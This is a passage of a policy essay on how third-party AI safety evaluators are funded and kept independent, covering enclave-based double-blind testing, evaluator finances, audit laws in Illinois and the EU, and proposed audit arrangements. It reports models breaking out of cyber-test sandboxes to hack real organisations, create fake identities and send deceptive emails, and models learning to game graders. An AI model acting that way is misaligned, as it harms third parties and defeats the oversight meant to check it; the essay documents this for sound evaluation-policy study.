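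Some tests use both public and private prompts. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* describes a safety test with 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones in each language. Other teams can study and repeat the public half. If the halves were equally difficult and a model passed about 50% of the prompts in each, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 1.3 percentage points between its two scores. A larger gap in favour of the public half would suggest that the model had learned from those prompts.

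The AAIMES Network warns that evaluators must withhold a large share of their test questions, because developers can use the public ones to generate similar training material. It considers its members well suited to hold private test data. Their public funding supports that view, though the network is recommending a role for itself.

Reed and colleagues argue that publishing even one example question from a private test, with dangerous details removed if necessary, would show readers what kind of knowledge the test requires without revealing the other questions.

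Vishwarupe and colleagues propose stricter rules for papers at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. They argue that the most consequential safety claims are often the hardest to reproduce. Under their proposal, authors would publish their material unless it was dangerous, in which case a confidential panel or approved auditors would inspect it. If neither could inspect it, the authors could mention the finding but not use it to claim that a model was safe enough to release.

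This rule matches the strength of a claim to the evidence others can examine, which seems right. But developers usually make their safety claims in system cards, which no conference reviews. The rule would have the most influence if governments or journalists began to treat claims without outside review as weaker evidence.

### The double-blind test of a Gemini model

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes the August 2026 pilot in which Google DeepMind, AVERI and their partners tried to protect a private test without handing the model to the evaluator. AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small, cheap model, with AILuminate prompts that no model had ever processed, on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm.

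This test and the separate one by Singapore's institute took place in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer. The chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory with a temporary key, so that the owner of the computer can't read it. The chip also signs a digital fingerprint of the software inside, which lets each side confirm that the enclave is running the software they agreed on. The full procedure has seven steps:

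1. The developer prepares its model and the code that runs it. The evaluator prepares its prompts and code, and they agree to work together.
2. One of them starts the enclave and pays for it, which gives it the power to switch the enclave off but no other privilege.
3. Each side requests the signed fingerprint and checks it.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, they exchange mock versions of the model or the test to practise on.
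5. Each side uploads its code and its secret material, hiding any parts of the code that it does not want the other to read.
6. Each side reviews the other's code. A program confirms that the hidden parts use only approved operations, none of which can send data out.
7. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test and sends the results to whoever they agreed should have them.

According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the model's responses. AVERI decrypted the responses and graded them itself. The evaluation was an advance on a 2024 trial by Anthropic and the UK institute, which used the same software but only public material (the old model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset).

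The pilot did not fully follow the procedure, however. Gemini relied on some proprietary Google code that would have taken too much engineering work to replace. As a result, "not all code could be inspected or allowlisted", which AVERI knew and accepted. Outsiders also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly from its published source, because each build includes private signing keys.

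Google's role was a bigger weakness. An enclave's security depends on the cloud company and the chip maker not working together to break it. Here, Google owned both the cloud service and the model under test, and its services signed and verified the fingerprint. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that this required more trust in Google. In its announcement, the company said that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", which is a stronger claim than the technical report supports. There is no sign that Google tried to see them, but an enclave on another company's cloud would have provided better evidence that it couldn't.

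Hiding the weights from the evaluator also makes it harder to confirm that the model in the enclave is the one customers use. An evaluator could reduce this doubt by sending the same harmless prompts to both and comparing the answers. A match would make a substitution much harder to hide, though it would not prove that the models are the same.

Trask and colleagues report no safety score and do not explain why. According to MINT Research's *AVERI tested Gemini on prompts Google was never allowed to see*, AVERI's confidential report to Google contained written findings and some small-scale measurements. The sample may have been too small for a reliable score, or the partners may only have wanted to show that the method worked. Outsiders cannot see the prompts, the responses or the findings. Anyone can put AILuminate's public prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite while Google offers it, but they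 will have no published result to compare with theirs.

Trask and colleagues estimate, based on earlier measurements, that the technology adds less than 5 percent to the computing required. They found that legal agreements and code review were the main obstacles. The technology may be harder to use with the most capable models. The model here ran on a single chip, whereas the largest models need many chips with encrypted connections between them. Half of the report's 30 authors worked at Google and the rest at its partners, so an outside security team should try to break the system before others rely on it.

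The US standards agency NIST runs a programme in which researchers volunteer their models for testing in a closed environment on data hidden from them, at first mainly for image analysis. This is simpler than a double-blind test, but the owner of a valuable model has to trust the agency with it.

### What research and commissioned work usually release

Evaluation research usually comes with a public method, and often with code, because other researchers expect to build on it. Reuel and colleagues released all the code for their survey, and anyone can set up a copy of the system. This was easier because they had no secret questions or unreleased model to protect. One senior author's funders include OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, so the work was not free of industry money.

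Commissioned work usually reaches the public as a summary in the developer's report. The report on Claude Opus 4 includes a private 33-question test of bioweapons knowledge from the professional services firm Deloitte, which was presumably paid for it. Reed and colleagues point out that the report gives no example question. Readers therefore can't tell whether the test requires simple facts or the planning and reasoning needed for a real attack.

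The two examples differ in subject as well as in funding. An evaluator with a government grant would also have to keep bioweapons questions secret. But safety is rarely a reason to hide the number of runs, the model's settings, the human scores or the terms of payment. Before signing the contract, when it can still turn down the job, a paid evaluator can ask for the right to publish these details.

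## Which model builds more capacity to evaluate?

An evaluator can refuse a contract with bad terms only if it has other work or enough money to wait. Both depend on its capacity, which here means skilled staff, sound methods, computing power, secure infrastructure and the ability to start testing when a developer is about to release a model. Fees, investment and donations can all pay for this capacity, but they differ in how fast the money arrives, how long it lasts and what the payer wants in return.

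### How much money evaluators have raised

Donors can match investors' funding, at least for one well-known organisation. METR raised around $71 million in commitments within six months, though donors may pay this over several years, so it is not METR's annual budget. METR plans to spend the money on studying what AI systems can do autonomously, tracking recursive self-improvement (AI that helps to build better AI), evaluating monitoring systems, assessing risks and investigating incidents.

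Irregular announced its $80 million raise in September 2025. Kovacs reported in *Irregular Raises $80 Million for AI Security Testing Lab* that the firm was building tools, testing methods and scoring frameworks for AI security. A year later, Globes reported in *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation* (2026) that Thrive Capital and Greenoaks Capital were leading a new round. The round, still open in late September, values the whole company at $1.5 billion, but the amount being invested is not public.

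At least one of these investors, Thrive, has also invested in a developer that Irregular tests. It led OpenAI's $6.6 billion funding round in October 2024, so unless it has sold its shares, it will own part of both companies. A damaging report on OpenAI could then cost Thrive more than it would gain from Irregular's reputation for honesty. There is no sign that Thrive has tried to influence a test, but a conflict-of-interest rule like Apollo's, which covers only money from developers, would not apply to this connection.

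Other evaluators have had much smaller reserves. Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024) reports reserves that averaged about nine months of spending, funded by a mixture of donations and contracts with governments and AI companies. Apollo was still looking for donors who would commit at least $1 million on a recurring basis. Nine months is not long to recruit and train a researcher and see results, so a cautious evaluator might not hire at all.

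### What each kind of money buys

The table shows how each funding source tends to affect the five parts of capacity. Nobody has measured these tendencies across the field, and a generous donor or a patient investor could reverse some of them.

| | Fees | Investment | Donations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled staff | Cover salaries while orders last | Can pay for many hires before the income arrives | Can support staff between orders, until the grant ends |
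| Methods | Favour tests that clients want again | Favours methods the firm can sell many times | Can pay for research that has no buyer |
| Computing power | The client can supply it or cover the cost | The firm can buy it in advance | Grants can buy it, and developers may donate credits |
| Secure infrastructure | The evaluator can include the cost in its price | The firm can build it before it has many clients | The evaluator must persuade donors that it matters |
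| Meeting a release date | Reward evaluators that are ready on time | Can pay for spare staff | Can pay for spare staff, if donors accept idle time |

Apollo's recent growth suggests that investment helps with hiring. In 2024, Apollo wanted to make its salaries less "uncompetitive", though all five people it had hired in the previous six months were its first choices. Four months after Apollo announced its seed funding, *Apollo Update May 2026* (Apollo Research, 2026) described a new San Francisco office with three people. Apollo wanted to expand that office to more than 10 people by the end of the year and planned to open another in Washington. Demand for its work had also risen, including from the US government, so the new money may not be the only reason for the growth.

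Donations can buy computing power without help from a developer. Epoch AI, for example, received a $600,000 grant for computing in July 2026.

A new evaluation method builds more capacity if it is published, because it can then help every evaluator, including competitors. If a firm keeps a new test secret because it hopes to sell it, only that firm's clients benefit. Donors may therefore be more willing than investors to fund methods that will be published. The difference is one of degree, since private firms do publish some of their work and their staff take skills with them when they leave.

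Meeting release dates requires spare staff, and these are expensive. Suppose that an evaluator receives ten requests a year at random times, each for a two-week test, and that a developer goes elsewhere if nobody is free. The average workload, a, is 10 × 2 / 52, or about 0.38 teams. The Erlang B formula, which engineers developed to plan telephone lines, gives the share of requests the evaluator must turn away:

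with one team: a / (1 + a) = about 28 percent

with two teams: (a² / 2) / (1 + a + a² / 2) = about 5 percent

With two teams, the evaluator rarely has to refuse a request, but each team spends only about 18 percent of the year on tests. If developers time their launches to compete with one another, requests will cluster and the evaluator will need even more spare staff. An evaluator that only sells tests has to charge enough to cover the quiet weeks. One that also does research can use those weeks for it, so combining the two may be cheaper than doing them separately.

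### Whether service work crowds out research

Evaluating a model before its release has a firm deadline, while research can almost always wait another week. A team that does both may therefore keep postponing the research, even if everyone on it thinks the research matters more.

Apollo Research sells evaluations and also studies why models scheme. By late 2025 it was hiring an engineer to run evaluation campaigns every couple of weeks on models from major developers. In May 2026 it made evaluations its second priority, behind what it calls the science of scheming, explaining that testing today's models "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do". Service work evidently did not stop Apollo from changing its agenda, but a stated priority doesn't show how staff spend their time, and they could still be spending most of it on campaigns.

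Apollo also considers the campaigns central to its research. Its researchers need to observe many leading models to tell a lasting pattern from one model's quirk. The campaigns may also have helped with one of its main questions, how models learn to game the people and systems that oversee them. Apollo says this has become much easier to study because examples now occur naturally.

Raising donations takes time away from research. In its 2024 update, Apollo Research said that fundraising had "meaningfully detracted" from the time its leaders spent on technical work and management. The effect is probably greatest in a small organisation whose leaders are also its most experienced researchers. Selling evaluations also takes time, since someone has to find clients and negotiate contracts. Apollo has not published figures that would let us compare the two.

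Donors may also commission work of their own. One large philanthropic donor asked Apollo to design a funding programme for interpretability research, and Apollo's interpretability lead was writing a long review of the field's open problems as part of that work. The work probably helped other researchers, but it took up a senior scientist's time.

An evaluator can do a lot of work on particular companies without charging them, as METR has. Between March and November 2026, it published four reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, two pre-deployment evaluations and the results of two attempts to defeat developers' internal monitoring. Such work can displace longer studies whether or not a developer pays for it. But because METR does not charge developers, it can decline a request without losing income, although it might lose access or influence.

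### Tests that developers have little reason to buy

Some important tests may never happen because no client wants them. In July 2026, Apollo argued for outside assessments of how developers train their models. According to MINT Research, Apollo doubted that it could sell these assessments as help with debugging. Developers already investigate the failures that make their products worse, and their own engineers are better placed than outsiders to fix them. But developers have the least reason to examine the questions that most need an outsider, such as whether training taught a model to conceal its aims.

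A developer that buys a test pays the whole cost but receives only part of the benefit, which is a familiar problem in economics. Suppose an assessment costs $1 million, saves the developer $300,000 and spares everyone else $5 million in expected harm. It is clearly worth doing, but a developer that considers only its own interests won't buy it. The assessment may even harm the developer if a bad result would delay a release or help someone sue. Strict rules on honest reporting would not solve this, because the developer would not commission an assessment in the first place.

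Apollo's study of reward-seeking is an example of what a developer might miss. Apollo tested several versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. In one scenario about breaking a promise, a late version sided with the grader against the developer's preferences 87 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for an earlier version. An evaluator with only the late version would have seen the behaviour but not that it had become more common during training.

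Developers carry out some of these checks themselves. Anthropic examined training environments before using them for Claude Mythos Preview. It acknowledged that it had not measured how well the process worked, and that it "did not catch every problematic environment in time to avoid training on it". An outside assessor might have found more problems or estimated how many Anthropic had missed. It could also have used what it learned at one company to help another, though Apollo expects this advantage only once such assessments become normal.

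Demand for unwelcome tests can grow. About four months after Apollo made its argument, OpenAI agreed to the embedded pilot, which covers part of its training. The Hugging Face attack and the attention that followed had given OpenAI a stronger reason to agree. Apollo also expects the assessments to be a small burden on developers, because they run alongside training and don't delay a release. But an evaluator can't build a permanent team on work that comes only after a scandal, unless donors pay the salaries between scandals.

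Donors probably neglect some work as well. A new discovery is easier to describe in a grant report than server maintenance or a repeat of someone else's test. Clients have little reason to inspect an evaluator's servers either, as long as the results arrive on time. In 2026, security or containment failed at three evaluators with different kinds of funding.

### One mistake at a shared supplier

In Irregular's cybersecurity tests, a model tries to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of information, an exercise called capture the flag. Developers switch off the safeguards that would normally block such attacks, to measure what the underlying model can do. If the simulation is not properly isolated, little else prevents the model from attacking real systems.

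Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains how the isolation failed. Anthropic had told Claude in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but Irregular's environment was online because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations, mostly by simple means such as exploiting weak passwords. In the most serious case, a model reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data.

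OpenAI (2026) describes a similar failure in Irregular's tests of its models. Both developers report that a model attacked a real website that happened to share its name with the fictional target in the test scenario. OpenAI treats this incident as separate from the Hugging Face attack. Frenkel's *How do you safely test 'superhuman' AI models?* presents the two as the same test, which overstates Irregular's part in the Hugging Face case.

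The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. The oldest of the three Claude models recognised that it had probably reached a real company but carried on. The newest stopped when it realised this, though Anthropic wanted it to stop sooner. Models that stop sooner would make testing safer, but an evaluator can't rely on a new model to stop when the test is meant to find out how it behaves.

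The earliest of Anthropic's incidents dates from April, and nobody noticed the open connection until late July. Anthropic found it only because OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack prompted it to review its records. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not detected the intrusions either. Anthropic acknowledges that it and Irregular could have checked the connections before testing, monitored the logs during the tests and read the transcripts more thoroughly.

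Anthropic published its findings on 30 July, OpenAI on 4 August and Meta on 5 August. Google confirmed only in September that Gemini had broken into three companies' systems. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports that Irregular told the developers in late July and later confirmed that all four cases had the same cause. Constantin therefore argues that the episode is mainly about how companies manage a supplier, rather than four separate cases of models escaping control. Constantin is largely right, although Anthropic also criticised how far one of its models went to publish malicious code.

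A shared supplier can correct a mistake for all its clients at once, but the correction can also reduce testing capacity for all of them. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts, and Irregular paused the tests in which OpenAI's models had reached the internet. Semafor reported in *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) that Irregular had cut off internet access for every model it tested and did not plan to restore it until it had a new process for containing them.

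### Irregular's response and its business

Irregular defended itself by telling CNBC that the incidents did not involve "a sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action" (quoted in Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* (2026)). The developers' accounts support this, but it offers little reassurance, because it means a specialist security firm left open a connection it was supposed to close. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Semafor that preventing internet access was a matter of "basic control measures".

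Irregular accepted some of the responsibility but also pointed to a particular setup in its clients' software. A Meta spokesperson, quoted by Willison, blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular". In November, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said that the isolation controls had not been configured and that the firm had fixed the problem the same day (EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026)). The error had lasted for about three months before the fix. Irregular also promised a white paper on how to contain models during cybersecurity tests, which could also help its competitors.

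The incidents seem to have done the business little harm. OpenAI and Anthropic continued to work with Irregular. Its chief technology officer, Omer Nevo, told Globes in September that the publicity had caused no damage, that work for the major developers had grown over the past year and that the firm now had 50 employees. Nevo had a reason to say so while the firm was raising money. But if investors pay the reported price, Irregular's value will have more than tripled from the $450 million that CNBC reported for 2025.

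This makes reputation look like a weaker safeguard than its defenders hope. Irregular made a basic mistake in its own speciality, several of its clients had to admit to break-ins, and it apparently kept growing. But few organisations can do this work, so clients may have had no alternative. They may also have thought the mistake was partly theirs, or cared more about the accuracy of Irregular's results, which the incidents did little to discredit. Clients might treat an evaluator caught falsifying a score very differently.

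### Failures at evaluators that charge no fees

Taxpayers fund the UK's AI Security Institute, and developers are not its clients, but it also had a containment failure in July. It had given agents internet access so that they could download tools as a real attacker would. According to OpenAI, the institute told the agents which simulated networks to attack, but not how they could use the wider internet. The institute later identified 19 events in which models had gone beyond the test. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another developer's models. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails.

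The institute's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers three days after the evaluation began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. Irregular and its clients took about three months to notice their problem. Two cases are too few to show whether public evaluators are generally more careful, but better monitoring would have helped Irregular regardless of who was paying.

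METR also had two security incidents in which outsiders tried to get into its systems. In one, in March 2026, a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal server through an app that AI had largely written. A flaw silently disabled the login check and left the app open to the internet for several days. METR (2026) reports that an attacker stole a key to publicly available models and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks, as much as Epoch AI's entire computing grant.

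Nobody noticed, partly because the developer had given METR those credits for free. METR therefore had no bill to check, whereas a paying customer would have had one. The key also had no spending limit, and METR's staff were used to heavy use and strange error messages from large evaluations.

In May, attackers who seemed to want money, and perhaps access to unreleased models, searched METR's public systems for weaknesses and tried to trick its staff into revealing their login details. Around the same time, METR had accidentally exposed a tool that could have given an outsider access to unpublished evaluation data, including some sensitive material from AI models. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw. METR found no evidence that the attackers had exploited it, and believes that nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident.

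METR told the relevant developer about the stolen key, but did not describe the incidents publicly until 31 August. It showed the text to several AI companies it works with and made minor wording changes in response. In an initial scan, it had found no evidence that agents in its own evaluations had hacked anyone.

After learning of the attacks in May, METR shut down nearly all its public services and its staff's access to sensitive data while it investigated. An evaluator in the middle of a three-day test could not easily do that and still meet the deadline. METR has since hired a security lead, separated its public systems from its internal ones and made plans to hire a full-time security engineer. Security staff may never run an evaluation, and their work goes unnoticed when it succeeds, but an evaluator still has to persuade its clients, investors or donors to pay for it.

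## Which arrangements could separate payment from control?

Paying for an evaluator's staff and security does not by itself determine who controls the evaluation. A developer that pays an evaluator usually also chooses it, agrees the scope, controls access and reviews the text before publication. A reform can remove one of these powers and leave the rest. Illinois and the European Union have both adopted rules that let the developer choose the evaluator.

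### Illinois: an audit that the developer commissions

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance. The requirement begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. It applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

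Under the Act, the developer chooses the auditor and may pay it. Neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the results, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The Act doesn't define a financial interest, but shares would presumably count and an ordinary fee presumably wouldn't, since the Act allows one. The Act doesn't limit how much of an auditor's income may come from one developer, how many years the auditor may serve or what else it may sell to its client. On a plain reading, an investor such as Thrive could still own part of both companies, because the rule covers only their stakes in each other. The auditor must, however, list its staff's conflicts of interest in its report.

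The Act sets the audit's scope but gives the developer some influence over it. The auditor checks compliance with the Act's section on safety frameworks, which are documents describing how developers will assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Because the developer writes its own framework, it can make vague promises, which will be easier to keep than precise ones. The Act also requires the auditor to assess the developer's internal controls, but not to test a model.

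The auditor is entitled to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. For security reasons, the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises or without taking notes. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and explain the redactions as far as it safely can. Even state officials have an express right only to a redacted version. But another clause exempts unredacted copies they hold from freedom-of-information requests, so the drafters probably expected the state to have some.

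A developer that breaks its own framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for a later violation. An honest auditor could therefore expose its client to a fine, and the client decides whether to rehire the auditor.

The audit duty is new in the United States. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first of its kind, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that similar laws in California and New York had no such requirement when Illinois acted in July. Under the Act, Illinois may let developers comply with a federal law instead, if that law requires independent audits that are at least as strict.

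### The European code: independence without a fee rule

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but Brundage and colleagues note that a developer that signs and follows it is presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the code's safety chapter may influence what is expected of developers worldwide. The European Commission says the chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting assumed there would be five to 15 such companies.

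The official English text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, defines an independent evaluator as one with "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer, and otherwise free from the developer's control in reaching conclusions. This is broader than the Illinois rule, but the code doesn't say how large a fee would create dependence. An evaluator would probably count as independent if it earned a twentieth of its income from a developer, but probably not if it earned half. An evaluator that takes no fee might still be operationally dependent if it can't do its work without the developer's unreleased models.

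Under the code, the developer appoints the evaluator and must give it adequate access, information, time and other resources. The code neither requires nor forbids a fee. The developer must explain its choice of evaluator in a report to the European AI Office, and include the evaluator's own report where confidentiality allows. Evaluators keep control over publishing their findings.

A developer can skip outside evaluation if its model is no riskier than one it has already assessed. It can also do so if an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days, finds no qualified evaluator, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when judging the model's risks. This exception is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but the developer decides who is qualified, so it could reject a strict applicant and report that nobody suitable came forward. It would have to justify this to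 the AI Office, which could ask who had applied.

The code gives evaluators more power after a model is released. Unless the model qualifies as similarly safe, the developer must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable public version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. It must publish its criteria for choosing evaluators, and it may not retaliate against those who test responsibly. It can delay publication of their findings by at most 30 business days, except where disclosure would be unusually dangerous. This resembles the safe harbour that researchers have asked for, though the developer still chooses which applicants get access.

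### AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves, which neither set of rules does. At low levels, the auditor examines one system and largely relies on the company's claims about the rest, while at high levels it examines the whole company and allows for the possibility that the company is lying.

| Level | Duration | Access | Auditor and pay | Rough cost |
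|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually a few weeks | Prompts to several versions of a model, its chain of thought, and some non-public information about that system | One organisation or a small team, with ordinary conflict-of-interest disclosures | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's internal signals, samples of training and test logs, records of computing use, safety documents and staff interviews | Accredited, with varied income, published terms and cooling-off periods | $1 million or more |
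| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, and authority to examine any system or decision | Several accredited auditors, paid by someone other than the company | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, model weights, training data and short-notice inspections | Several teams, probably with government involvement | Several million dollars a year |

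After three weeks of testing, an AAL-1 auditor might report no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. The testing would miss abilities that take sophisticated methods to bring out, and anything the company hid. At AAL-2, the auditor would repeat a sample of the company's own tests and confirm that the model it examined was the one on sale. These checks could expose carelessness or selectively chosen results, but not a secret training run.

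An AAL-3 auditor would watch major decisions as they happen and account for the company's use of computing power, which should reveal most attempts at concealment. AAL-4 is designed to catch a company determined to cheat, and might one day help the United States and China verify an agreement on AI safety. It would include destroying some chips to check whether anyone had tampered with them.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for leading AI companies and AAL-2 as an early goal for the most advanced of them. In January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with prompt and substantial investment. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI resembles AAL-2 in its length and in some of the access Apollo had, but AAL-2 also covers the company's wider practices.

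The paper's rules on pay are less strict than its general argument might suggest. At every level, it bans payment that depends on results, and it warns that this ban is not enough. But it requires funding from outside the company only at AAL-3, which nobody can yet carry out. Developers may therefore still pay for every audit that is currently practical, though the paper called for progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026.

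For now, Brundage and colleagues rely on other safeguards. Lead auditors should own no shares in the company they audit, and audit firms should keep auditing separate from consulting. People who have recently left the company could contribute narrow technical work but not lead the audit. Firms should also avoid depending heavily on one client. Other professions often cap a single client's share at 10 or 15 percent of a firm's annual fees. If all clients paid equal fees, a firm would need at least seven of them to meet a 15 percent limit and at least ten to meet a 10 percent limit. If only five to 15 companies build the most advanced models, an auditor that worked for nobody else might need most of them as clients. The paper suggests that AI may need a higher limit, or that auditors could take on other kinds of work.

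### Six ways to move the powers

The alternatives differ in which powers they take from the developer. The table gives a plausible version of each, because most published proposals leave some details open.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who selects the evaluator | Who sets the scope | Who publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled industry fund | AI companies, by a formula | The fund | The fund | The fund or the evaluator |
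| Company pays but does not choose | The developer, at a fixed price | A regulator or other neutral body | The same body | The evaluator, after redactions |
| Random assignment with repeat checks | A central pool | A lottery among qualified evaluators | A regulator | The regulator |
| Government evaluator | Taxpayers | The government | The government | The government |
| Accreditation | Usually the developer | The developer, from an approved list | The developer, above a minimum standard | Usually the developer |
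| Demand from insurers or customers | The insurer or customer | The insurer or customer | The insurer or customer | Often nobody |

### A pooled industry fund

The most detailed plan comes from Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie, writing for Tech Policy Press. Leading companies would pay into a common fund, for example 0.05 percent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. That would be about $10 million for a company spending $19 billion and $50 million for one spending $100 billion. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose and pay the assessors, approve a set of methods and rotate assessors after a set period. Assessors would have a protected way to report interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

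Their model is TÜV, the German inspection organisations that grew out of an association founded after a brewery's steam boiler exploded in 1865. More than 20 entrepreneurs set up that association themselves, which is encouraging for a voluntary fund. But a boiler owner would bear much of the loss from an explosion, whereas an AI disaster could mainly harm other people, so developers may have less reason to pay for strict inspectors.

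The fund could also become dependent on developers in the evaluator's place. Under the formula, the largest contributor might pay five times as much as the smallest, which would give its threat to leave more weight. Under the plan, the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, would bring the founding members together and provide the first money. That would get the fund started quickly, but it would also give the companies under assessment a large say in its early rules. A compulsory levy would remove the threat to leave, though companies could still lobby over the methods the fund approves.

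### Assigned evaluators and repeat checks

A government could require the developer to pay a fixed fee and have a regulator appoint the evaluator. Illinois's Act already charges large developers a share of the cost of administering the law. The state could collect audit fees in the same way, but the Act does not provide for this.

A fixed fee matters because a developer that negotiated the price could underfund an evaluator it did not want. If a separate body appoints the evaluator, the evaluator also can't hope for the developer to rehire it, though its staff may still want jobs there and the firm may want to sell the developer something else. The evaluator then has to please the appointing body, and if that body wants to avoid disputes, evaluators may learn to find few problems.

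Choosing evaluators by lottery limits the discretion of the body that assigns them. The Gujarat experiment is the best evidence for combining a lottery with central payment and unannounced repeat checks, but the state had dozens of auditors to draw from. If there are four qualified AI evaluators and conflicts of interest rule out two, the developer has an even chance of guessing which one it will get.

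Repeat checks also deter an evaluator less when it does few audits. If a second team repeats one audit in five, an evaluator that does ten audits has an 89 percent chance of being checked at least once, compared with 36 percent for an evaluator that does two. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an oversight body could have a second auditor redo an audit with the same access. The developer would have to keep the original model and records for this to work. A different result would not prove that the first auditor was careless, because competent teams can disagree.

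### Government evaluators

A government evaluator has no client to lose, and it can see classified information, which matters for tests involving weapons. Thurnherr and colleagues distinguish evaluations that a government develops itself from those it develops with contractors. Using contractors brings in outside skill, but it also creates another body that chooses and pays evaluators and may favour some of them.

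Public money doesn't guarantee access or time, as the UK institute's short test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed. A legal power to demand access would help more than a larger budget, but a government may hesitate to use that power against companies that it wants to succeed or buys from.

Governments can hire good evaluators if they are willing to pay for them. The experts who led drafting of the European code credit the UK institute's success in recruiting to unusually high salaries, its own head-hunters and fast hiring. They urged the European AI Office to adopt similar methods and expand its AI safety unit to 100 people. Brundage and colleagues say the UK institute has £66 million in annual funding and more than 100 technical staff, and that its American counterpart is much smaller. They favour private auditors partly because they don't want to rely on governments alone for expertise and speed.

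### Accreditation

Under accreditation, the developer still chooses and pays the evaluator, but the evaluator has more to lose. Brundage and colleagues propose certificates at several levels, with specialist endorsements in fields such as biosecurity. Academics could train for a certificate and earn extra money from audits, while people without one could still do limited technical work. Thurnherr and colleagues also recommend accreditation, along with brokers to connect evaluators with AI companies. A broker could weaken the developer's control if it proposed the candidates, but not if it introduced whoever the developer asked for.

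Gujarat's auditors could lose their certificates for filing inaccurate reports, but many filed false reports anyway. Certification therefore also requires someone to inspect the auditors' work. Brundage and colleagues want a body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after Enron's collapse to supervise the auditors of listed companies. The AI body would set standards, inspect audits, withdraw credentials and fine offenders.

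Established firms could use accreditation to keep out competitors, for example by insisting on expensive procedures that add little. The paper proposes a board that has many members from outside both the AI and auditing industries, draws on varied funding, and lets several governments appoint and remove members. Sharing this power among governments would make it harder for one of them to capture the board, but it could cause deadlock when they disagree.

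Auditors may also refuse the riskiest jobs if a single lawsuit could bankrupt them. Brundage and colleagues support limited legal protection for auditors who follow good practice, but warn against letting both the auditor and the developer escape liability for harm. This caution is justified because the threat of lawsuits appears to affect how financial auditors report.

### Insurers and customers

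An insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk, which makes it a promising buyer of honest audits. Brundage and colleagues call insurers "natural principals for auditing services", meaning they are well placed to hire auditors. Two of the paper's authors work at one, the AI Underwriting Company, but the reasoning is sound for losses that an insurer would have to pay.

Having insurers pay for audits works less well for catastrophes. Suppose a policy pays at most $500 million and an incident causes $50 billion in damage. The insurer would bear 1 percent of the loss, so it would have little reason to pay for an audit that mainly guards against the other 99 percent. According to the paper, insurance is likely to work best for the ordinary risks of using AI products, rather than the deeply uncertain risks of developing new models. Insurers also compete for customers, so a developer that can't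 choose its auditor might choose an insurer with lenient auditors.

Some insurers have begun to exclude harm caused by AI from their policies, while others sell special cover for it. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to rule quickly on requests for exclusions, so that businesses know which risks are uninsured. Tech Policy Press argues that strong liability laws are also necessary, because a developer that will not have to pay for harm has little need for insurance.

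Business customers and government departments could refuse to buy from unaudited developers. Their influence depends on how much a developer needs their business, and some developers, such as Safe Superintelligence, do not focus on selling to companies. Customers also care most about the products they buy. A hospital might pay to learn how often a model gives bad medical advice, but it has little reason to pay for an investigation of how the developer uses AI internally.

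### One audit under two schemes

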